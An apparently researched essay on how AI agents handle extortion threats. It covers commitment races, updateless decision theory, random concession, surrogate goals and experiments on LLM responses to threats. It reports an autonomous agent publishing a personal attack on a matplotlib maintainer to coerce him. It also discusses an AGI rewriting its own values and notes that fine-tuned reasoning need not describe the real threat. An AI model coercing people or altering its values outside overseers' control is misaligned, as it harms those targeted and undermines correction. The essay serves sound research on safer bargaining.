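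Exchanging source code doesn't determine who holds the stronger position. In Armstrong's formal version, the countess's program runs the baron's program to find his tactic and then accepts it, and the baron's program first checks that she will do this. Armstrong wrote this asymmetry into the programs. He also warns that the programs may loop forever against other opponents.

The virus example also depends on who commits first. The agent is in the baron's position if the researcher reads its code and responds to it, but the researcher is in that position if he commits first. The table compares an agent that refuses everyone with one that makes an exception for threateners who would go ahead regardless.

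| | Agent refuses everyone | Agent pays only threateners who would go ahead regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher releases the virus only if he expects payment | Both 0 | Both 0 |
| Researcher releases it regardless | Both −150 | Agent −100, researcher +100 |

For any fixed researcher, the agent does at least as well with the exception as without it. But a researcher who knows about the exception gains $100 million by becoming the kind of threatener it covers. Whether the agent should make the exception depends on whether the researcher committed before or after he could take the agent's policy into account.

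Formal logic gives the refuser no advantage either. Each side's policy can be written as a program that outputs 1 or 0, where 1 means "release" for the researcher and "pay" for the agent. An unconditional refusal always outputs 0, and an unconditional threat always outputs 1. Because people choose what the numbers mean, swapping the labels would turn any purely abstract proof that the refuser wins into a proof that the threatener wins. If each program instead runs the other before it answers, neither ever finishes.

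Any advantage for the target must therefore come from the payoffs. An unconditional threat loses the researcher $150 million whenever it meets an unconditional refusal, while making no threat would lose him nothing. The threat is profitable on average only if more than 60% of the agents he might meet make the exception. Once the virus is out, the target has no similarly safe option, but it needs only one policy to cover every threatener.

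### The commitment race

Each side gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), argues that this can push agents into committing too soon. He discusses agents that look only at the expected consequences of their acts and ignore history, such as whether somebody created their predicament on purpose. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. When two of them meet, the one that commits first controls the other.

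Each agent learns about the other in its own order, so "first" depends on which commitments an agent already knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a large number of commitments at once. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory before becoming updateless, and the race to commit first gives it a reason to think less.

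If each side commits without knowing the other's commitment, they can lock in a disastrous outcome. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each decide to punish bullies heavily and later find that they define bullying differently. One bases its definition on the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

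Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing power and one can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 for the agent that can use everything and 33 for the other. If each adopts the solution that favours it, their claims add up to 117 units, and each regards the other as a bully. Similarly, two agents that disagree about the default in an extortion case could each refuse what it takes to be the other's threat.

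Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI agents. He says software can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its code, and can more easily convince others that it has done so. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. Soon after learning of updateless reasoning, he resolved to be updateless himself, and he says he is glad he had no way of making the resolution stick. He holds these claims tentatively and isn't certain the problem is a big one.

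### Learning and firmness

In a race to commit, updateless choice has a drawback that it doesn't have when the threatener only predicts and responds. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves.

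The other driver can predict Alice perfectly and normally responds in whatever way suits him best. If her policy is to swerve whenever he goes straight, he goes straight and she loses 1. If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, he swerves and she loses nothing. But he might be what Macé and colleagues call the crazy type, who always goes straight. Let p be the probability of this. Alice's average results are then:

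- always going straight: −10p
- swerving if he goes straight: −1

Alice should always go straight if p, the chance that the other driver has already committed, is below one in ten. Now suppose both drivers reason like Alice and neither can see the other's policy before committing. If each thinks p is below one in ten, going straight looks best to both given their priors, meaning the beliefs they held before observing anything. Both therefore commit to going straight, and each loses 10.

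Alice can always avoid the crash by waiting to see what the other driver does, but anyone who knows she will wait can make her swerve. Committing protects her from this pressure, but she may commit based on a bad guess. Even thinking about what a clever opponent would do gives her information about his policy, and he can exploit her if she is going to act on it. She therefore has a reason to commit before she has thought very much. She can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on what she had learned.

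Yudkowsky disagrees. He argues that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to each piece of news in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Learning that a threatener has committed therefore doesn't force it to give in. In his view, commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when someone presents them with a commitment.

Researchers who think the trade-off is real accept that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. They say the hard part is deciding, from its prior, how far its later acts should depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors will choose differently and may end up in conflict. Greater intelligence doesn't clearly help, since an agent's opponents become more intelligent too. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he can't derive his solution from first principles. He has described some properties he thinks a solution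 must have, and one of them, conceding at random, applies directly to extortion.

An agent could compromise by being updateless about what it observes but accepting whatever it calculates. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. But if it reads the researcher's program and calculates that he is committed to releasing the virus unless paid, it will pay him, and he can exploit this by writing such a program.

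### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent systems have no reason to rush their commitments. An agent only has to commit before it examines the other side, and it can put off doing so for as long as it likes. Both sides can therefore think carefully, try to choose claims that are likely to be compatible, and commit before examining each other.

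The proposal also limits the damage if they guess wrong. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each penalty triggers a smaller one in return, until each side is left with 47%. A small overlap wastes 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Larger overlaps waste much more. If each side had claimed 60% under the same rule, each would have kept only 20%.

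Within days of publication, the writer found what may be a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception and yield to anyone who made an unconditional demand before learning of the exception. This looks harmless, since the exception can't encourage people who don't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, those who blindly make extreme demands do best, and the race starts again. The same exception arises in the virus example, where an agent can save itself $50 million by paying a researcher who committed before he could have known that it would pay. The writer still thinks the rule for shrinking penalties would keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. But extortion leaves little room for small overlaps, because the target thinks the threatener is owed nothing.

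### Commitments that an agent can revise

An agent may also commit before it has thought of an important possibility. Macé and colleagues ask what Alice should do if she commits to going straight without ever having thought of the crazy driver, and thinks of him only when she sees the other car coming straight at her. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan anyway. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the new possibility at the start, and follows the policy that looks best under that prior. If Alice decides she should have put the chance of a crazy driver above one in ten, she swerves.

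In the virus example, the agent may realize only when the message arrives that some researchers would release the virus regardless. Let c be the share of such researchers it should have expected among possible threateners, and assume the rest predict it perfectly. Refusing then loses $150 million × c on average, while paying loses $100 million whichever kind of researcher the agent meets. The agent should pay only if c is above two-thirds. For a demand of $10 million, the threshold would be one-fifteenth.

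An ordinary threatener can exploit this. The normal driver foresees that going straight will make Alice think of the crazy type, so he goes straight, and she swerves. She loses 1 where a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can both always follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior and always be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer the first property, even though it sometimes leaves the agent open to exploitation. An open-minded agent facing extortion therefore has to judge how common committed threateners are, since every threatener would like to be mistaken for one.

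### Whether external binding escapes the race

A frozen account doesn't depend on the agent's prior, but owners and threateners can still race to bind themselves. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before seeing that they are incompatible.

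AIs could try to avoid a conflict between their commitments by promising to drop a demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts that this would work, because an AI that will drop its demand gives others a reason to make high ones. He also treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory (UDT) as itself a commitment, so on his view an AI can enter a commitment race through either updateless reasoning or external binding.

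An asset freeze has one advantage over a locked-in claim to 60%. It demands nothing from anyone, so a thousand owners can freeze their accounts without conflicting with each other. A freeze conflicts only with a threatener who has committed to going ahead, and then the timing matters. If the owner publishes the freeze before the researcher sets up his program, a researcher who checks will stay away. If the program is already running, the freeze comes too late, as it would after the virus is out.

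The researcher can also skip checking whether an account is frozen and rely on the base rate of unfrozen accounts. A freeze he never looks at does not deter him. Not looking is a real risk, though, so this works for him only while unfrozen accounts are common.

Someone could bind the threatener instead of the target. In Armstrong's story, the countess's brother, an archduke, tells the baron that he will shoot him if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. This works if the archduke has a superior position to the baron, who then has to treat the archduke's policy as fixed. The equivalent for the virus would be a penalty for releasing it, whether or not anyone pays. If the researcher was certain to face a penalty of more than $100 million, even a guaranteed payment would leave him worse off. Unlike a refusal, the penalty breaks the symmetry between the two sides, because it changes what the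 threatener gains. But the authorities have to announce it before he commits, and he has to expect them to catch him.

### Conceding at random

Yudkowsky's way of dealing with committed opponents comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the second player thinks an even split is fair, but the first demands $6. The second player should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then makes slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share, even after committing to the demand beforehand. The second player still gets $4 most of the time, whereas a strict rule of rejecting unfair offers would leave that player with nothing.

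In extortion, the threatener's fair share is what he would have if he did nothing, so the target only has to make the threat slightly unprofitable. The researcher loses money on average whenever the chance of payment is below 60%, so an agent known to pay 59% of the time deters him about as well as one that never pays. If he makes the threat anyway and releases the virus when refused, an agent that pays 60% of the time loses $120 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $150 million.

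The saving depends on how much the threatener loses from a refusal. The next table keeps the demand at $100 million and the harm to the agent at $150 million.

| Threatener's loss from a refusal ($ million) | Agent must pay less often than | Agent's average loss at that limit, if threatened ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60% | 120 |
| 50 | 33% | 133 |
| 10 | 9% | 145 |
| 1 | 1% | 149.5 |

Against a threatener with almost nothing to lose, random concession is nearly the same as always refusing. It helps more when the demand is small. If the researcher asked for $10 million and still stood to lose $150 million, the agent could pay up to 94% of the time, and a threat made anyway would cost the agent about $19 million on average.

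The agent has to know the threatener's payoffs to set its probability of paying. If it believes that a refusal would cost him $150 million when the true figure is $50 million, and it pays 59% of the time, he makes an average of $38.5 million per threat. An agent that knows nothing about his payoffs is safer refusing. An agent that does randomize must draw only once per threat. If it drew again each time he repeated the message, a second message would raise the chance of payment from 59% to 83%, and the threat would become profitable.

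An agent that concedes at random also has to abide by the draw. When the result is "refuse", it can still pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, so it needs the same firmness as an agent that always refuses. An owner could enforce the result externally, with software that makes the draw and locks the account if the result is "refuse". Random concession reduces the loss from facing a committed threatener but doesn't end the race to commit, because the threatener can commit to punishing any target that pays less often than he thinks it should.

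### Threats that do less harm

When both sides hold firm, the threatener carries out the threat. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk looks for ways to make that outcome less destructive without changing who gives way. It focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Formally, let p be the list of programs the agents would have used, and let f be a function that changes those programs. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement over a set of such lists if, for every p in the set, each agent does at least as well under f(p) as under p.

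A surrogate goal is one way to achieve this: the owner gives the agent an additional goal so that threateners target it instead of what the owner cares about. DiGiovanni defines a surrogate threat as one that would cost the threatener something to carry out but would not harm the target's original goal. The agent must be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener very slightly more to carry out.

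In the virus example, the owner could make the agent dislike the researcher burning $149 million of his own money exactly as much as it dislikes a market crash. The researcher could then threaten to burn the money if the agent doesn't pay. He has a reason to prefer this threat, because carrying it out would cost him $1 million less than releasing the virus.

| | Researcher threatens to release the virus | Researcher threatens to burn his money |
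|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | Owner −100, researcher +100 | Owner −100, researcher +100 |
| Agent refuses | Owner −150, researcher −150 | Owner 0, researcher −149 |

If the agent pays half the time, the surrogate threat cuts the owner's average loss from $125 million to $50 million and the researcher's only from $25 million to $24.5 million, so threatening is still unprofitable for him. But the surrogate has to cost him nearly as much to carry out as the original. If he had to burn only $1 million, he would profit from threatening any agent that paid more than 1% of the time, and the owner would face threats that the virus alone would never have prompted.

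Another method is renegotiation. Each side submits a program that makes its usual demands but proposes a less harmful outcome if the demands clash, provided that the other side's program does the same. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that. With renegotiation, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they fight without the device. They could instead agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

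Neither method requires the parties to agree on what is fair, which is what the AIs in Kokotajlo's example failed to do. But each party may worry that the other will take advantage of the reduced danger. An owner whose agent has a surrogate goal loses nothing when the agent refuses a surrogate threat, so he might make it refuse more often. A researcher who expects this would do better to threaten the original goal. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could reassure him:

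- Participation independence: the agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the scheme.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

An agent that asks for 60% whether or not the other side joins meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% had it known the other side would stay out. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, an owner should install the surrogate goal before deciding how firmly the agent will bargain. Otherwise someone who no longer has anything at stake in the threats would be setting the agent's policy.

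The parties may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. Existing results show that agents can have an individual interest in using the same improvement, but these results assume that the agents commit independently and can verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances. This is difficult to verify by reading even a short program. A surrogate goal might require less verification if the other side only had to check that the owner had changed the agent's goals and handed the decisions over to it.

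DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't think this is guaranteed. A hasty commitment could rule them out. So could a well-meant rule by developers that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, because the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in a crisis when nobody is available to approve it.

The main obstacle to using a surrogate goal against present-day extortion is that the threatener has to take part. He must know about the surrogate goal, believe that the agent really has it (which researchers have begun to test with language models), and expect to be paid as often as before. A researcher who studies the agent's code might be persuaded, but a ransomware operator who sends the same automatic demand to everyone will lock the real files.

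## How current AI systems respond to threats

Surrogate goals, random concession and updateless refusal all depend on an agent responding to a threat as its designer intended. Most AI agents now run on language models, which contain no written decision procedure that a designer could check. How a model responds to a ransom demand depends on its training, its owner's instructions and the wording of the demand. It might refuse because it reasons about policies, because training made refusal its usual answer, or because it didn't understand the demand. The threatener loses the same amount in each case, but the owner needs to know the reason to judge whether the model will refuse again.

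### Answers to decision-theory questions

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which someone else's prediction of the agent's choice affects the outcome. Some questions test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma. Others test capability. In one, the model must decide whether Alice, who is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. This question bears on extortion because an agent that pays whenever it sees a demand could likewise gain by not seeing the demand.

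The researchers measure how alike two models are by how often their answers to these questions match. Two models that answered at random would match about 34% of the time. A high score doesn't show which theory the models favour, since two models that always answered as CDT recommends would match on every question. It also doesn't show whether the models would act alike under threat, which a group of similar agents needs to know before relying on a joint refusal.

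A more direct test of updateless reasoning would keep the threat the same and vary how accurately the threatener predicts the agent's response. In the virus example, refusing is the better policy only if the researcher predicts correctly more than 60% of the time.

| How the model decides | Researcher is right 50% of the time | Researcher is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless reasoning | Pays | Refuses |
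| CDT, after the message | Pays | Pays |
| Habit of refusing | Refuses | Refuses |

A model that refuses at 90% might be following a policy or a habit, and only its answer at 50% shows which. Even a model that gives the updateless answers in both columns may only be repeating arguments from its training text, which probably includes much of this literature.

Answering a question about a threat also differs from handling one. In a questionnaire, the model picks one of a few options, and its choice has no consequences. An agent that controls an account receives the threat among many other messages, has a payment tool and a deadline, and may have orders to keep a business running. The same model might endorse refusal in a questionnaire and pay when acting as an agent. Slama, Souly and colleagues point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that nobody had rigorously tested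 whether models have consistent preferences that influence what they do. Threateners and owners therefore both take a risk if they rely on an agent's stated view of extortion.

### Models that receive a threat

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus respond to threats. They wanted to give the models a surrogate goal, so they first had to measure how the models behaved without one. All three models are now several generations old.

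They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy an expensive listing in its directory. Each scenario comes with three versions of the threat:

- The default threat would harm the target. ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant unless David pays.
- The surrogate threat would cost the threatener just as much but leave the target unharmed. ScamCo will burn its own money instead.
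- The pointless threat concerns something that nobody in the scenario cares about, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The model acts for the target and must either give in or refuse. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often it gives in.

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. This would have made the experiment trivial, since a model that refuses every threat already treats default and surrogate threats alike. To make the responses more varied, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a longer prompt instructing the model to maximise expected utility, ignore weak or empty threats, and always give in to highly effective ones. Its examples of effective threats include a kidnapper who demands $50,000 for a child and a hacker who demands $10,000 not to publish a company's customer data.

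One set of instructions was enough to replace the original refusals, which shows how little they depended on any view about extortion. But the instructions came from the party the model was supposed to obey, so the trials don't show that a threatener could have done the same.

The prompt also makes the experiment unsuitable as a test of updateless reasoning, because it instructs the model to weigh the harm against the demand after the threat arrives, which is how a CDT agent decides. In the ScamCo scenario, David has some idea of what the rumours would cost ScamCo, but no information about how well ScamCo can predict his answer. Two of the prompt's other effective threats may not be extortion. An employee who asks for a raise and will otherwise join a competitor may simply prefer the other job, and a business that threatens to open a rival store may expect to profit from it. A model that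 learned from these examples would have no basis for distinguishing extortion from hard bargaining.

In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, which could not hurt anyone, as readily as to default ones. No decision theory in this debate recommends this. The researchers suspect that models learn this behavior from their training text. Stories contain few truly pointless threats, so if a character demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves otherwise, the reader can assume that someone fears the loaves. A model that predicts how such a story continues will often predict that the target pays.

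These experiments leave out much of what matters in extortion. The threatener never studies the model, changes his demand or sends a second message. The model has no money of its own and recommends a choice to a person whose interests it serves. When a model declined to answer, the researchers ran the scenario again, but an agent that did not answer before the virus's deadline would in effect have refused. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals, although others had studied bargaining between language models more generally.

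Researchers have also tested whether models make threats themselves, but those tests don't show how models respond to threats. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to look for harmful behaviour in frontier models from six developers. It cites a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A model that would never do this might still give in when someone does it to its owner, because training a model not to coerce people doesn't teach it how to respond to coercion.

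### Installing a response

Oesterheld and colleagues then tried to make the models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to the default threat. This is harder than making them always refuse, because how often a model should give in varies by scenario. If it gives in to a threat to spread rumours in 4 of 20 trials, it should give in to a threat to burn money equally often.

The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The next was fine-tuning, which they applied only to GPT-3.5, using 69 of the scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. The most successful version trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats with the answers it had already given to the matching default threats. These answers included reasoning about the original harm, so the model learned to respond to a threat to burn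 money with reasoning about, say, rumours. The researchers expected that this might confuse the model, but it worked surprisingly well. As a result, the model's written reasoning does not necessarily describe the threat it faces.

The remaining two methods split the task into three steps, each done by the model in a fresh conversation. The model first decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as the default one, then decides whether to give in, in a conversation that never mentions the burning. One version uses prompts for every step, and the other uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

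The three-step method uses separate conversations so that the part of the system that makes the final decision doesn't know the threatener will only burn his own money. A model that knew this might see that no real harm would follow and refuse more often, which would ruin the scheme. An updateless agent wouldn't need the fact hidden, because it could know it and still answer as planned.

To measure success, the researchers took the difference between the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change and the probability of giving in to the default threat before it. They squared this difference and averaged it over all scenarios. They could only estimate each probability from a limited number of trials, and chance variation makes the squared difference look too large. If a model gives in exactly half the time in both cases, 20 trials of each will show an average squared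 difference of 0.025, as if the two rates were 16 percentage points apart. Their estimate subtracts this error:

(X̄ − Ȳ)² − s²_X/n − s²_Y/n

Here X̄ and Ȳ are the observed shares of trials in which the model gave in, s² is the variance within each set of trials, and n is the number of trials in each set. The result can be negative when the true difference is close to zero.

Fine-tuning matched the default responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. This ranking was the same for every model, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to default threats almost unchanged, and neither made models more likely to give in to pointless threats.

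The methods differed more clearly in their side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a brush fire approaching a house full of cash. These tested whether models had begun to care about burning money in general.

| Method | Match with default responses | Approximate change in behaviour where nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
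| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Poor | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% |

On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mostly because the model declined to answer more questions. With the same prompt, GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method works best overall.

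Newer models might do better with a simple prompt, so the ranking may not last. But the experiment shows that developers can install a threat response quite precisely, at least for threats that resemble the training examples. An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 3 percentage points, but the same average could come from a model that responds perfectly in 99 scenarios and is off by 32 points in the hundredth. An extortionist who can try many approaches would look for such a scenario.

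### Willingness to make commitments

A model's responses to threats also depend on what it is willing to commit to beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, changes to bargaining that leave every side at least as well off. In the center's agenda, DiGiovanni lists the failures to look for. A model might endorse such a commitment, perhaps because a user asked for it, or fail to suggest a less harmful arrangement when one is clearly advisable. It might misunderstand the idea after reading a definition, or treat disputed questions as settled. It might also commit in a high-stakes case without first gathering relevant information, despite having the time and tools.

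That last failure is the hasty commitment that Kokotajlo feared agents in a race would make. An agent can refuse every demand and still have a surrogate goal, so an owner's instruction never to pay would not necessarily count as a failure. An instruction never to change its goals would be more likely to count as one.

The plan is to test AI systems first in conversations, then in negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and later in more realistic simulated environments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for the tests and a rough account of which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the centre has posted a brief report on its initial evaluations, but a lack of staff is slowing the programme.

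DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. His impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. If so, an owner shouldn't count on a model to work out for itself which commitments are safe to make under threat.

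### What training selects for

Whether training alone produces an agent that refuses to give in to threats depends on what the training rewards. A developer might hope that it would, since agents that refuse lose less to a threatener who can predict them.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make responses that earned a high reward more likely. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the virus example many times, and x is the probability that it pays when the message comes. The researcher runs a copy of the agent once and releases the virus if the copy pays, so he also releases it with probability x. The agent's average result, in millions of dollars, is

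−x(150 − 50x).

The agent loses $100 million on average if it always pays and nothing if it never does. Raising x, the probability that it pays, brings more threats, which changes the average result at a rate of −(150 − 50x), but it also reduces the average loss per threat, which changes the result at a rate of +50x. The first effect is always larger, so the agent does best when x is zero.

Ordinary reinforcement learning captures only the second effect. It compares the rewards of different responses to the same message, where paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. It doesn't reward refusal for preventing threats, because episodes without a threat contain no decision to reward. At x = 0.5, raising the probability of payment by one percentage point costs the agent about $1 million on average, but the learning method measures a gain of $250,000, so it trains the agent to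 pay.

An agent that refuses to pay may not keep refusing. While its probability of paying is exactly zero, it receives no threats, so training on threats cannot change its behavior. If that probability rises slightly, perhaps because the developer has trained the agent on other tasks, a few threats arrive, and training on each one makes the agent pay more often.

Topper's evolutionary simulations copied the agents with the highest total scores. These scores reflect the threats an agent avoids as well as its losses when threatened. A developer who compared complete agents in this way would favour agents that refuse to give in, provided that the simulated threateners could tell them from those that pay. This method takes many more trials than training on individual responses, because it uses only one total score per agent.

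*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) addresses a related weakness, using Newcomb's problem as an example in which CDT and EDT reach different conclusions and neither accurately captures the causal structure of the environment. However, an agent that plans for the worst case won't necessarily refuse to pay. If it thinks the researcher might release the virus whatever it does, the worst result is a loss of $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so an agent following a simple worst-case rule would pay.

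Developers also train models by grading their answers to written scenarios. These scenarios usually begin after the threat has arrived, so a grader who favors the answer that leaves the target better off will reward paying. Developers can tell graders to reward refusal instead, but the model then learns only which answer to give, not the developer's reasoning about policies.

### A trained habit against a reasoned policy

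A trained habit of refusing can deter a threatener as well as a reasoned policy does, and may be easier for him to predict. The habit can fail more often without inviting threats if the threatener loses more when he is refused. A 3% failure rate would not tempt the researcher with the virus, who needs a 60% chance of payment. But a threatener who makes the same $100 million demand and loses only $1 million from a refusal would gain about $2 million per threat on average.

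An extortionist may get more than one attempt. If each rewording of the demand has an independent 3% chance of success, 23 versions give him about an even chance of being paid, and 100 versions give him about 95%. An updateless agent would choose a single policy for the whole series of messages. An agent that refuses out of habit responds to each message separately, so when it answers the hundredth, it doesn't take into account that it has already refused the same demand 99 times.

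Small changes in wording can considerably affect how models respond to threats. In experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it, and so gave in to pointless threats until the researchers clarified the prompt. Their detection step looks for threats to burn the threatener's own banknotes, a description that doesn't cover threats to shred the notes or destroy digital currency. The researchers did test whether fine-tuning carried over to one different kind of threat, by training only on threats that would be immoral to carry out and testing on the others. But every scenario still presented the facts in one short text and asked for one of two answers.

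A threatener could also present the demand as an overdue invoice, or claim that the owner has approved the payment, and the agent might not recognise it as a demand it would normally refuse. Orders from someone with real authority are a greater danger, because training also teaches models to follow instructions. In the workplace experiments on promises, the larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, and an agent that gave up refusing threats as easily would not protect against extortion.

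A habit of refusing threats also fails when paying is the better policy. An agent with this habit, like one following a fixed rule, refuses to pay even a researcher who is only guessing. It might also refuse an employee who asks for a raise, if it was trained to treat every "or else" as extortion. An updateless agent would pay the researcher, and it would also handle the employee's request correctly if it had a good account of the default.

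Updateless reasoning shares these weaknesses. If an agent built on a language model works out its policy in text each time a demand arrives, a misleading message can distort the calculation, for instance by persuading the agent that the threatener can't predict it. The same training that shaped the agent's habits also determines whether it acts on its conclusion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that credibly commit, before bargaining starts, to limits on how they will decide, such as never accepting less than 50%. Training alone doesn't set such a firm limit. Training a habit or a way of reasoning can make refusal more likely, but the agent can still send the money.

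## What external binding adds and what it costs

External binding is meant to remove an agent's ability to give in to threats, regardless of how the agent was trained or how it reasons. How much this adds to an internal policy of refusal depends on whether the binding removes that ability, whether a threatener can verify it before acting, and whether the threatened party can undo it once the threat arrives.

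### Three tests for a binding device

The table starts with an updateless agent's own policy and then lists ways of binding the agent or its owner.

| Device | Does it remove the ability to concede? | Can a threatener verify it? | Can the threatened party undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner policy of refusal | No | Only by reading or testing the agent | The agent can pay if its reasoning or training fails |
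| Agent without payment authority | For the agent, not for its owner | Yes, if someone he trusts confirms the account's rules | The owner can restore the authority |
| Second approver | Only if the approver would say no | He can confirm the rule but not the approver's answer | Agent or owner can persuade the approver |
| Separate negotiator | No, since someone else still controls the money | Hardly, because anyone can claim to lack authority | The owner can overrule the negotiator |
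| Legal ban | No, it adds a penalty | Yes, the law is public | Not openly, but the target can pay in secret |
| Change to the agent's own code | For the agent, while the change lasts | Only if he can read the code that is running | The agent may be able to change it back |

If the market crash would cost the owner $150 million, a researcher who finds that the agent can't pay will send his message to the owner instead. The owner can restore the agent's authority in minutes and has the same reason to give in as a CDT agent.

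Suppose an agent always asks a second approver for permission to pay, and the approver agrees half the time. The researcher makes no threat because he needs a 60% chance of payment, but a threatener who would lose only $10 million from a refusal needs just a 9% chance and goes ahead. The approver's own stake also matters, because a business partner who would suffer in the crash is under the same pressure as the agent, while a bank officer with no stake in the market is not.

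A separate negotiator may have their own interests. In *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione*, a 1998 Italian Senate bill on kidnapping for ransom, Nieddu, Salvi and colleagues complained that unscrupulous professionals had replaced the families' own envoys as negotiators and protected the kidnappers' interests more than the hostages'.

An agent can also bind itself by changing what it values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a story about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wants only to make paperclips. Someone could extort concessions from it by threatening to destroy paperclips. To deter this, it gives itself an enormous penalty for ever giving in and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. This helps only if others can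 at least partly observe what the agent values.

The weak point of self-modification is that an agent that has rewritten its values once may be able to do so again. Miller and colleagues argue that others will put less trust in such an agent's reputation, because it could break a promise and then rewrite itself to win back their confidence. In the story, the AGI searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goals. A threatener who wanted to rely on the change would have to make the same search.

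A sincere change of values has one advantage over a frozen account, because an agent that hates giving in has no reason to change itself back, whereas an owner who still wants to pay the extortionist will look for a way around the freeze.

### Italy's freeze on the assets of kidnap victims' families

Italy has used this form of binding on people. From the late 1960s, criminal gangs kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom, and some magistrates froze the families' money on their own initiative. A decree of January 1991, which parliament made law in March, required magistrates to do so.

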